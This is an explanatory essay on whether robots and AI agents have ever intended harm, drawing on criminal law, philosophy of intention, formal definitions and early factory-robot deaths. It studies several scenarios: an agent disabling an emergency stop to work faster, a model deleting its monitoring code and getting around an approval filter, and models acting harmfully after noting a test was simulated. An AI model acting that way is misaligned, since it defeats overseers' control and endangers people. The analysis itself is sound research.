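# Have AI Systems Ever Caused Intentional Harm? The Record of Robots and Autonomous Systems

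## What "intentional harm" means for a machine

Harm is intentional when whoever causes it aims at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Whether a robot or an artificial intelligence (AI) system has ever caused harm in that sense is a separate question from whether such machines have hurt anyone, which they have. *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from NIOSH, the US federal institute for research on workplace safety, reports 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Driverless cars, automated weapons, chatbots and software agents have also had a part in injuries, deaths or damage.

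A plain yes or no is misleading because a program can break something because doing so helps with a task that a human set. Such a program need not want to hurt anyone, but the harm isn't just a breakdown or bad luck either. The dispute is over whose intention, if anyone's, lay behind a given harm. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) asks the legal version of that question: who, among the people who built, sold and used a system, shaped the conditions that made the harm possible?

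### Robots, autonomous systems and agents

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. NIOSH counts welding arms in fenced cells, drones, powered exoskeletons and self-driving vehicles as robots, so you learn very little about how much a machine decided from hearing that "a robot" hurt someone.

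An autonomous system is a physical machine or a program that chooses some of its actions without a human approving each one. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a passage. An agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps to pursue a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

A fixed-program factory arm decides almost nothing. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a trained operator usually takes the arm through its task at low speed with a hand-held control box, and the arm then repeats the task. The recorded movements contain no information about who is nearby, so the arm will swing even if someone is standing in its path, unless a sensor or a gate switch cuts the power.

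A driverless car recalculates its movements many times a second. Cameras, radar or laser sensors feed software that estimates what is around the car and where each thing is heading. A planning program compares possible paths, scores them for safety, legality and progress, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. If the system works as intended, it treats a pedestrian as an object with a predicted path and a very high penalty for collision. Engineers wrote or trained every stage of this process, but nobody chooses the car's individual movements.

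With a language-model agent, the human contribution is further from the act. Developers first adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. They then adjust the weights again based on people's ratings or success at tasks. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then writes a command. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next step. The loop can run for minutes or days. Nobody writes the plan in advance, so the agent can come up with an approach that no person considered and carry it out on someone's server.

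### Five causes of harm

Imagine a warehouse where a wheeled robot carries pallets, and suppose it breaks a worker's leg. The same injury could have any of these causes:

- Malfunction: the obstacle sensor fails, and the robot drives on as though the aisle were empty.
- Working as designed in a dangerous setting: the robot follows its fixed route exactly, and a manager has sent the worker into the aisle without switching it off.
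- Deliberate human use: a colleague with a grudge takes the remote control and steers the robot into the worker.
- Pursuit of an assigned goal by a harmful route: a software agent with orders to speed up deliveries turns off the emergency stop, because stops cost time, and the robot fails to brake.
- Harm sought for its own sake: the controlling software steers at the worker although no delivery, score or instruction gains anything by it.

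An injury count would show one broken leg whatever the cause. If the machine malfunctioned or had a dangerous setting, nobody intended the injury, though somebody may have been careless. If a person used the machine to act on a grudge, the intention was human. The machine itself could have intended the harm only if its software took a harmful route to its goal or sought harm for its own sake. Popular fear is almost entirely about the last of these.

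AI researchers do not always use words the way a newspaper reader would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, that actor is the user. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system lacks the relevant knowledge, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from many parties at once, with no single one at fault. "Misalignment" therefore covers both the agent that disabled the emergency stop and software that seeks injury for its own sake. According to a footnote, the paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a learned "instinctive" bias and even a system that training has led to "honestly believe"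 the harmful act is good, so a finding of misalignment in this sense is much weaker than a finding of intent to harm.

A widely used database of AI risks can mislead in a similar way. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and labels them by cause (human or AI) and by intent. It counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which can include harm that is expected but not aimed for, such as the pain a dentist causes. The entries also describe things that might happen, so a label of "AI, intentional" is no evidence that any AI system has intended anything.

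### Four grades of guilty mind

Criminal law has long had to distinguish aiming at a harm from merely causing it, and its terms are more precise than those of everyday speech. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have drawn on, defines four grades of culpability. To illustrate each one, suppose a driver hits a pedestrian.

A driver who steers at a neighbour he hates acts purposely, because hitting him is the driver's "conscious object". A driver fleeing a robbery who sees a man in the road and keeps his foot down acts knowingly if he is aware that the collision is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. A driver who takes a residential street at 80 miles an hour and hopes that nobody steps out acts recklessly, because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who misses a crossing while looking for a song on the stereo acts negligently,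 because he fails to notice a risk of that kind that he should have noticed. The neighbour, getaway and speeding examples come from the opinions in *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court sentencing case.

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross lapse. Negligence is judged by what a reasonable person would have done, which is a stricter standard than what people usually do. Rane (2024) notes in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the average person may sometimes text while driving, but the reasonable person would not.

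Awareness of the risk separates recklessness from negligence. Two drivers can each glance at their phones for two seconds and hit a pedestrian. If only one of them thought "this is dangerous" and carried on, he was reckless, while the other was negligent. A film of the road would not show the difference. The distinction is even harder to draw for machines, because it is unclear what would count as having that thought.

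Under the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely", so the getaway driver kills knowingly, not intentionally. A case summary by the American Law Institute (2021), which wrote the Code, quotes Justice Elena Kagan's explanation that knowledge requires awareness that the result is practically certain, "whatever his affirmative desire". Knowledge still ranks just below purpose in culpability and well above carelessness.

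### Means and side effects

A person can aim at a harm without wanting it for its own sake. In an example from LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, Wilma bombs a plane to kill Fred and Betty, and all one hundred people on board die. She kills Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly. If Wilma has nothing against Fred and Betty and only wants to inherit their money, their deaths are a means, an outcome she needs for her goal, and she still intends them. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe as saying that it is nonsense to deny that you intend the means you take to your chosen end. The other ninety-eight deaths are a side effect, an outcome Wilma brings about without needing it.

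One can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the plan would have failed without the harm. Wilma would still have inherited if the ninety-eight had parachuted to safety, but she would have got nothing if Fred and Betty had.

By this check, the warehouse agent disabled the emergency stop as a means, because the faster deliveries depended on it. The worker's broken leg was a side effect, because the pallets would have arrived just as fast had the worker jumped clear. If software can intend anything, this agent intended to sabotage a safety device but did not intend to injure anyone; at most it acted with knowledge of the danger or in disregard of it. Whether a machine intended harm therefore has to be decided separately for each harm. Attaching a condition to the plan would not change much. The Code generally treats a conditional purpose as a purpose, so an agent that disables the stop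 only when it falls behind schedule is in the same position as one that does it every time.

### Whose intention?

Hilbert argues that the intention behind an AI system's output is always human. A person chooses every machine-learning system's objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing, before any learning takes place. Other people pick the training data, decide where to deploy the system and with what safeguards, type the instructions, and monitor or fail to monitor the system for trouble afterwards. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker chooses the die's shape but not which face comes up, and is answerable for bad rolls according to what he knew or should have known about them. In Hilbert's view, the intention would stop being human only if a system could replace its own objective with one that owed nothing to any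 human input, and he holds that no existing system can.

This seems right for most cases as an account of who should be held responsible. It does less to settle whether the machine aimed at anything, because Hilbert's terms partly assume the answer: he uses "goal" for what the function encodes and reserves "intention" for the human act of choosing it. His favourite comparison, between developers and parents, even suggests that the machine could have intentions too, since parents may have to answer for bullying that their child intended. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets aside consciousness and free will and describes AI systems as showing "functionally intentional behaviour" when they pursue an objective, arguing that much of the theory of intention fits any planner with goals and limited resources. A developer could therefore be responsible for an event in which the software was also,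 in this thinner sense, aiming at something.

Responsibility can also be hard to trace to a person in practice. Negligence requires foreseeable harm, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that foreseeability is difficult to show against someone who merely gave an agent a task, though this should become easier as agents' typical behavior becomes widely known. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that when many agents act on one another's output, the chain of responsibility may have no single endpoint.

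### What could count as evidence

Courts cannot observe a person's intent directly, so they infer it from conduct. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI, using the goal a system works towards as a stand-in for a guilty mind. The inference depends on how specific the goal is. For example, an instruction to maximise user engagement at all costs, which foreseeably leads to addictive content, might point to recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent.

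A confused machine can behave the same way as a malicious one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI company whose model deletes the code that monitors it. The model may only have been trying to make the program run faster, and then a crude filter that holds destructive commands for human approval would fix the problem. But a model trying to escape monitoring would find a way around the filter. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on how to tell such cases apart, assumes that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment. The researchers built six practice settings in which models do worrying things, and their procedure begins by listing possible explanations.

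Agents, unlike factory arms, also leave written reasoning. A transcript in which a model writes that an action is out of bounds and then takes it is weaker evidence than a confession, because a chain of thought may leave out some of what drives the action. The natural explanation is that the model knew it shouldn't but wanted to succeed. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay by someone who trains very small models to add three-digit numbers and tries to work out what happens inside them, asks what that explanation establishes. Still, the text can be strong evidence against some explanations. If a model has just written that a server belongs to a stranger, it is hard to argue that it mistook the server for part of its exercise.

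Changing the circumstances is usually more informative than reading the transcript. In resampling, investigators re-run a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing one fact, and see whether the action changes. If the warehouse agent leaves the emergency stop alone once delivery times no longer count, it was acting for the sake of speed. If it leaves the stop alone once the instructions plainly forbid touching it, it may have misread what its users wanted. This is Wilma's parachute check, but investigators can actually carry it out on a machine.

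Such tests depend on good comparisons. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares claims about scheming AI to earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, and calls for proper control conditions, fewer anecdotes and less unwarranted talk of minds. A model may also write that it is in a test, a problem with no close parallel in chimpanzees. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replayed a real incident in simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. The company is cautious about how far this result applies to the real world.

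Inspecting a model's internal states could in principle show whether its written reasoning matches the computation behind the act. Shah and colleagues list this among the hoped-for uses of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, but in April 2025 they judged the field too young to deliver it. Rane points out that "intent" is also hard to define in terms of a model's weights. Even an investigator who could read every number in the model would have to decide which pattern of numbers counts as an aim.

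## Theories of intention and whether a machine can meet them

Philosophers have not agreed on a test of intention that an investigator could run on a machine. Conradie (2014) names the theories of Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman as the three most influential. Daniel Dennett's theory is just as important for machines, because he meant it to cover them as well as people. The word also has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and doing one thing with the further intention of achieving another. Questions about harm mostly concern that further intention, such as the purpose of shoving someone or deleting a file.

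### Reasons, plans and predictions

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Anscombe identified intentional actions as those for which the question "Why?" has an answer that gives the agent's reason. In her best-known example, a man moves a pump handle to pump water, pumps the water to fill a house's tank, and fills the tank because the water is poisoned and he wants the people inside dead. Each step is explained by asking "Why?" about the one before it. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on the book, explains that these answers run in the opposite order to the man's own reasoning, which starts from his goal and works back to the means.

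Anscombe also held that the man knows what he is doing without having to watch himself do it. She compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If the list and the basket differ, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket.

A factory arm's stored positions are something like the shopper's list, since the controller moves the joints to match them. But only the engineer who recorded the movement can explain why the arm swings left. A language-model agent will give a series of reasons for what it does: this command is to get a password, the password is to open a server, and the server is to pass a test. It is much less clear whether those reasons guide the agent's actions, like the shopper's list, or only describe them, like the detective's. The model might be inferring a plausible purpose for its own behaviour, as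 an onlooker would.

Davidson added that the reason must cause the action, and in the right way. In his example, a climber realises he could save himself by letting go of the rope holding his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His motive caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally. A transcript could mislead in the same way if it contained a stated wish to get rid of a file and, much later, a botched command that happened to delete it.

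For Bratman, an intention is a commitment within a plan. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a person in London who can want to be in both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow but can't intend to fly to both. Once you settle on Los Angeles, you look for a flight, turn down invitations that clash with the trip, and don't reconsider without a reason. A factory arm makes no such commitment. A language-model agent may write a to-do list, work through it for hours, and replace a failed step with another that serves the same goal. This looks a lot like commitment, though a fragile kind, because anyone who can edit the text the agent is working from can change its plan.

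Programmers have also built software on Bratman's model, storing beliefs, desires and intentions as separate items, so an investigator could look up the intention. Ashton mentions an argument that this support is partly circular, because Bratman's theory and the AI research of the 1980s influenced each other. Language models do not store intentions as separate, labelled items.

In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it has them reliably predicts what it does, and there is no deeper fact to look for. You could predict a chess program's moves by tracing its code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. With the factory arm, this approach gains nothing and can produce wrong predictions. Someone who thought the arm wanted to weld car doors would expect it to stop when no door arrived, but a simple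 arm would keep going through the same motions. With a language-model agent, assuming that it is trying to pass its test is often the only practical way to predict its next command.

A common complaint about Dennett's account is that it attributes goals too easily, since "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior quite well. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case. A harder problem for judging harm is that we can usefully describe a system as having goals and still not know whether a particular injury was one of them.

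### Does intention need a conscious mind?

Many people would reject all of this because they think a program is not aware of anything. John Searle gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook that lets him answer written questions in Chinese. People outside receive sensible replies, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. If intending requires understanding, a language-model agent that merely runs a program has no more intentions than the factory arm does, however well it plans.

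It is hard to say how much consciousness an intention needs. Drivers change gear on purpose without thinking about it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) draws on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions like this are intentional even though no conscious decision precedes each one. But Schlosser also requires the person to have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A machine that has never been conscious cannot have done this, so most of the objection from consciousness still holds. Criminal law also gives the objection some support, since courts have acquitted people who did in their sleep what would otherwise have been a crime.

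On the other side, Ashton argues that intentional acts are not unique to humans. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, and octopuses use tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action places goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. A language-model agent could belong in this middle category, although its planning is far more elaborate than a spider's.

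There is no accepted test for whether a language model is conscious. If intention requires consciousness, then whether a language model intended harm must be answered "no" or "unknown" for every incident, and evidence about what the model did can't change that. Computer scientists who define intention formally set consciousness aside and consider only what an agent is trying to achieve. Showing that a system meets their definitions therefore doesn't answer Searle's objection.

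### Losing the reason to act

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed of these definitions. An agent intends an outcome of its action if it would no longer have a reason to prefer that action to an alternative were the outcome guaranteed to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow regardless, she would stop watering them.

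The result matches the earlier check on Wilma, the plane bomber. She would have had no reason to plant the bomb if Fred and Betty had been about to die anyway, but she would still have had a reason if the other passengers had been the only ones about to die.

In symbols, π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π̂ is another policy that it could have followed. U is utility, a number for how good the result is by the agent's own standards, and E is the average over everything that depends on chance. Y is a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

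E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held as π would have made it]

and no smaller set would do instead. The left side is what the agent can expect from its actual choice. The right side is what it could expect from the alternative if it got Y for free. When the right side is at least as large, wanting Y explains the choice.

The condition about smaller sets deals with mixed motives. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. None of these reasons would be enough on its own to make her donate, and she intends all three outcomes. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but adding the newsletter to the set makes no difference, so the condition leaves it out.

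The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which Y is held fixed, so that lucky outcomes don't count as intended. For example, a video recommender might score points whenever somebody watches. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender did not intend that viewing, because it would have happened whatever was on the screen.

### A delivery robot with numbers

Suppose a hospital delivery robot finds a man standing in a narrow corridor. It can shove him aside, or it can hold back and drive on only if the way is clear. The robot gets 10 points for arriving on time. It loses 1 point for the energy a shove takes and 3 for injuring someone, a penalty its designers set far too low. The man won't move by himself, and a shove is certain to move and injure him. Shoving therefore scores 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 points and holding back scores 0, so the robot shoves him.

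To apply the definition, make each outcome certain in turn and see whether holding back would then be worth at least 6 points.

| Outcome made certain | Value of holding back | At least 6? | Did the robot intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is out of the way | 10 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| The delivery is on time | 10 | Yes | Yes, as the goal |
| The man suffers the injury | −3 | No | No |

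If the man were out of the way, the robot could drive past without touching him and collect its 10 points. But if he were going to be hurt anyway, say by tripping, and were still blocking the corridor, the robot would do better to shove him. The injury was no reason to shove him and counted slightly against it. The robot therefore moved the man as a means of collecting the points, and his injury was a side effect.

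### How the definitions differ

Ward and colleagues built on the definition of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The older definition first uses much the same check as theirs to identify which variables the agent acted to affect, such as whether a patient lives. The intended value is then the one the agent rates best among those it thought possible. A surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation acts to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she did not intend the death, because she rated survival as better. The two definitions give the same result for the delivery robot.

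The two definitions differ on the case of a user who falls asleep with the app running. Suppose this is the best possible result for the recommender, but it cannot influence whether it happens. Ward and colleagues point out that under the older definition, the recommender intends only that result and not the ordinary viewing that it brings about by choosing what to show. The newer definition avoids this problem, which seems a clear improvement.

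A deeper problem with both definitions is that the answer depends on how the analyst describes the event. If the robot cannot represent a man who is moved but unhurt, the analyst might treat "moved and injured" as one outcome. If that single outcome were certain, holding back would score 10 − 3 = 7 points, which is more than 6, so the robot now intends the injury. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same effect in a version of the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley so that a man's body will stop it before it kills five others. That person intends to hit the man but not to kill him, unless the model treats the hit and the death as one variable. They think merging the two is appropriate if the agent "cannot even imagine" one without the other. Whether a learned machine meets that condition depends on its internal representations, which are hard to read.

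Whether the robot intended to move the man also depends on which alternatives are compared with the shove. Suppose the robot could also have taken a detour that arrives on time but uses 5 points of energy, for a total of 5. If the shove is compared only with the detour, the robot shoved the man to save energy and did not intend to move him, because a clear corridor would not make the detour any better. Moving him becomes intentional again if the comparison also includes holding back. A company's lawyer and an injured man's lawyer would therefore have reason to choose different comparisons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the set of alternatives will often include doing nothing and whatever society regards as the right thing to do, and they accept that people may disagree about the correct model.

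They also define blame separately from intention. Leaving aside any sacrifice that acting differently would have required, an agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is the amount by which its action raised the probability of that outcome. The delivery robot gets the maximum score of 1 for the injury, although it didn't intend to cause it. If a shove caused injury only 30 per cent of the time, the score would be 0.3. The analyst can also use the probabilities the agent should have assigned, so over-optimistic estimates are no excuse.

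Ashton instead bases the definition of intention on criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, could foresee causing it, and aimed at it. Means count as intended here too, even if the final purpose is good. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Moving the man in the corridor is therefore directly intended, as before.

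English law also recognises "oblique" intent, which covers side effects that the actor knows are virtually certain. Ashton includes it in his scheme, and it corresponds roughly to acting knowingly in the Model Penal Code. Since a shove is certain to injure the man, the robot obliquely intends the injury, at least if it can represent that certainty. If the risk of injury were only 30 per cent, the robot would not obliquely intend it, and the question would be whether it was reckless. If shoves worked only half the time but every successful shove caused an injury, the robot would still obliquely intend the injury, because the test is whether the harm would follow if the plan succeeded.

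One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent looks too broad. It lets a court infer an aim whenever the agent could have acted in a way that was foreseeably less likely to produce the result. Read literally, it means the robot directly intended to injure the man, even at a 30 per cent risk, because holding back was less likely to injure him. Ashton defends the rule by saying that courts apply it in practice when someone fires a loaded gun at a person's head, but he concedes that a machine that avoided every such result might never leave the garage. The narrower test of Ward and colleagues is more useful for working out what a machine was trying to do.

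### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can look up how many points a real system assigns to an injury. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. Let Γ stand for the agent, thought of as something that responds to each situation M with a policy. The agent behaviourally intends Y if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y made certain)

and again no smaller set will do. In other words, an investigator brings about the outcome in advance and watches whether the agent changes course. Ward and colleagues prove that this gives the same answers as the utility-based definition if the agent picks the best policy in every altered situation and changes its policy only when it has something to gain.

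The investigator would test the delivery robot by clearing the corridor. If the robot then drove straight past a bystander, it had been shoving people to get through, but if it left its route to hit him, its behavior would need a very different explanation.

One real case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the far right. Researchers trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely, and then moved the coin. The program ignored the coin, even when it was directly in front of the program, and ran on to the end of the level. Making the coin easy to get did not change what the program did, so the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course to collect them, so it did intend to get the coin.

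Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", the model gave hints about yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and continued if the user said "apple" instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first and then changed its approach.

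These are demonstrations rather than measurements, and one of them shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. The model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the word appeared. The added sentence was supposed to change only whether the user already knew how to make C-4, but in either case it also changed something else about how the model handled the request. Investigators who edit real transcripts, as in resampling, face the same difficulty.

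### Agents that don't plan, and a score for intention

Some of the most successful game-playing programs are model-free, meaning that they don't predict the consequences of their actions. During training, the program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. Afterwards, it looks up an action for each situation. Such programs seem not to meet Ashton's condition that an agent foresee the result.

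Ashton and Franklin argue that it should not. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of producing a result if they want it, believe the action might produce it, and act because of that belief. Reward during training could count as wanting, and the raised probability of an action could count as believing that it works, though they admit that this may be "stretching belief too far". They also use another of Duff's tests, which counts an effect as intended if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. By that test, the delivery robot intended to move the man but not to hurt him, because its shove would fail if he stayed put but not if he walked away unhurt. They conclude that a model-free program has intentions only when considered together with the environment in which it learned, so an investigator would need the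 training data as well as the program.

CoinRun shows that the training reward alone is not a reliable guide to a program's aim. The program was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right. An investigator who looked only at the reward would have misidentified its aim, and only moving the coin revealed the mistake.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes grading whole systems rather than single acts. Its Functional Intentionality Test scores five features from 0 to 4: stable purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence over time, and coherence between means and ends. The average places a system at one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. An imagined contract-drafting assistant that revises clauses with little supervision scores about 3.0, the second-highest level. Because memory, planning depth and access to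 tools all affect the score, designers can lower it, for instance by making the system forget between sessions.

The proposal lists its own limitations: no studies have validated it, the thresholds are provisional, and a system might behave differently when it is being scored. Because the scores are weighted equally, a system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would average 3.2 and land at the second-highest level, although an agent that foresees nothing can hardly intend the harm it causes. Even a perfect score would show only that a system could pursue a harm deliberately, and any harm it did cause could still be an accident.

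### Could a machine be guilty of a crime?

The law doesn't currently treat AI systems as legal persons, so any liability must fall on people or companies. Someone who uses a program to commit fraud is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool. Liability is harder to assign when a program learns to commit fraud without anyone asking it to, a case the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch call a "hard AI crime". The owner may not have intended any fraud. As Ashton points out, the owner can't be an accomplice either, because that requires someone else to have committed a crime, and a program can't commit one.

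Judges rely on a human's intention when they can find one. In 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that a cryptocurrency firm's program had made at about 250 times the market rate, after a fault at the exchange left the program without price data. The programmer had set that price nine months earlier. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court decided the case on what he knew and intended when he wrote it. This approach is unlikely to work for a system that learns its own behaviour.

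Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, has argued since 2010 that a machine could meet the requirements for criminal liability. A crime consists of a prohibited act and, usually, a mental element such as knowledge or intent. On his account, a robot that moves its arm performs an act, has knowledge if it takes in and processes data from sensors, and has intent if it works towards a goal. He argues that criminal law doesn't also require feelings or a moral sense. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. One of their illustrations is the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project that bought goods from hidden online markets, including ecstasy tablets. Because it chose them at random, it illustrates the prohibited act better than the mental element.

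Critics of this position say that a conviction expresses blame, and that it makes no sense to blame something that cannot understand why its act was wrong. Hallevy's supporters can answer that courts convict companies, which feel and understand nothing. Ashton finds the comparison with companies promising but points out that they consist of people who do have intentions, which seems a serious weakness in the analogy. Hallevy's argument shows that a machine can satisfy a thin reading of the legal terms, but not that satisfying this reading is enough to justify punishment.

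Abbott and Sarch start from that justification. In their view, conduct is criminally culpable if it shows insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. An AI system that pursued goals, gathered information, was aware of its legal duties and breached them anyway might show such disregard. They suggest inferring its intentions from actions that make an outcome more likely. Used alone, this test would have the same problem as Ashton's broad rule, because the shove also makes the injury more likely.

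An obvious objection to punishing AI is that deleting a program doesn't make it suffer, and the threat of punishment won't deter software that doesn't fear it. Abbott and Sarch reply that a conviction could still condemn the wrong on behalf of its victims and give developers a reason to take more care. They still oppose punishing AI, because more modest changes to the civil and criminal liability of humans could achieve most of the same good.

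Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that present AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, and that people could escape liability by delegating to software if liability depended on proving intention. They would instead hold the people and companies behind an AI system to objective standards of reasonable conduct, or have the law ascribe an intention to the program based on what it did. Contract law already does something similar. Rane describes *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man had to honour an offer he said was a joke, because the buyer could reasonably take it seriously.

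Ashton and Franklin raise a difficulty for any approach that focuses on careless conduct: some acts are wrongful only because of their purpose. Traders routinely cancel orders, for example, but placing an order intending to cancel it, in order to mislead the market, is an offence called spoofing. A court could not use a duty of reasonable care to identify which of a program's cancelled orders were spoofs. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the law should ascribe the intention from the pattern of trading, and in a blatant case this would probably work. But an ascribed intention only settles who is liable. It is not evidence that the program was trying to mislead anyone, and a court could rely on it without determining whether the program was.

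## Accident investigations of factory robots, driverless cars and flight controls

Robots and automated vehicles have killed people since at least 1979, and investigators and courts have reconstructed some of the deaths step by step. In the cases below, they found no machine that had a goal of harming anyone. The factory robots mostly had no way to detect a person, and the cars and aircraft acted on incorrect information about what was happening around them.

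These investigators were not looking for intent, however. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal Uber crash, that it does not assign fault or blame. The NTSB determines a probable cause and recommends ways to prevent future accidents. Courts do assign fault, but only to people and companies.

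Engineers spelled out most of these machines' goals in advance, as a list of positions or a set of rules for steering and braking. For a machine to have a goal of hurting people, someone would have had to design it in. The evidence against machine intent is therefore much stronger here than for a language-model agent, which works out its own plan. It is weakest for the early factory deaths, where investigators had no detailed log of what the machine did.

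### Robert Williams at Ford, 1979

The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* lists the death of Robert Williams, a Ford worker in Michigan, as the first caused by a robot. According to Judge Sullivan's 1987 Michigan Court of Appeals opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Williams went up to the third level of an automated storage area to look into a malfunction, and one of the system's transfer vehicles struck him from behind and crushed him.

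Sullivan dates the accident to 26 January 1979. The museum dates it a day earlier and says the robot's arm hit Williams on the head while he was fetching a part from a bin. The court's version deserves more trust because a jury had already heard the evidence. But the appeal judges were deciding who should pay, so they didn't need to work out why the vehicle moved when it did.

The jury held Litton Systems, which designed and built the storage system, liable for negligence and awarded $10 million. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in the same dispute, reports that Litton settled for less. This is hard to reconcile with IFLScience's report that the payout rose to $15 million in 1984. Litton then tried to recover its money from Ford, arguing that Ford had let Williams in without proper training and without using the lockout, which keeps machinery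 from moving while someone is inside. The courts rejected the claim on a point of law, so they never decided whether Ford had also been careless.

The fault that Williams went to investigate may not be what sent the vehicle into him, although Levin's phrase "malfunctioning robotic machine" implies that a malfunction was the cause. If the vehicle was making a routine trip through an aisle where nobody had cut the power, it was working as designed in a dangerous setting. According to the museum, the family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. If they were right, it probably couldn't detect Williams, in which case it couldn't have aimed at him.

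### Kenji Urada at Kawasaki, 1981

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries' plant in Akashi, Japan, died in July 1981. He had entered a prohibited area to repair a robot, and its arm pinned him against a machine that cuts gears, according to a press report based on details from the regional Labour Standards Bureau and reposted on a blog as *Homicidial robot* (2020). IFLScience adds that he had jumped over a safety fence and reportedly switched the robot on by accident.

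A worker can start a robot by accident when restoring its link to another machine. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a technical note from the Japanese labour ministry's industrial safety institute, describes an accident involving an unnamed worker, who may have been Urada. He noticed a problem in a machine that operated together with a robot, switched off the link between the two, and adjusted the machine by hand. When he switched the link back on, the robot's arm, which had been stationary behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the machine.

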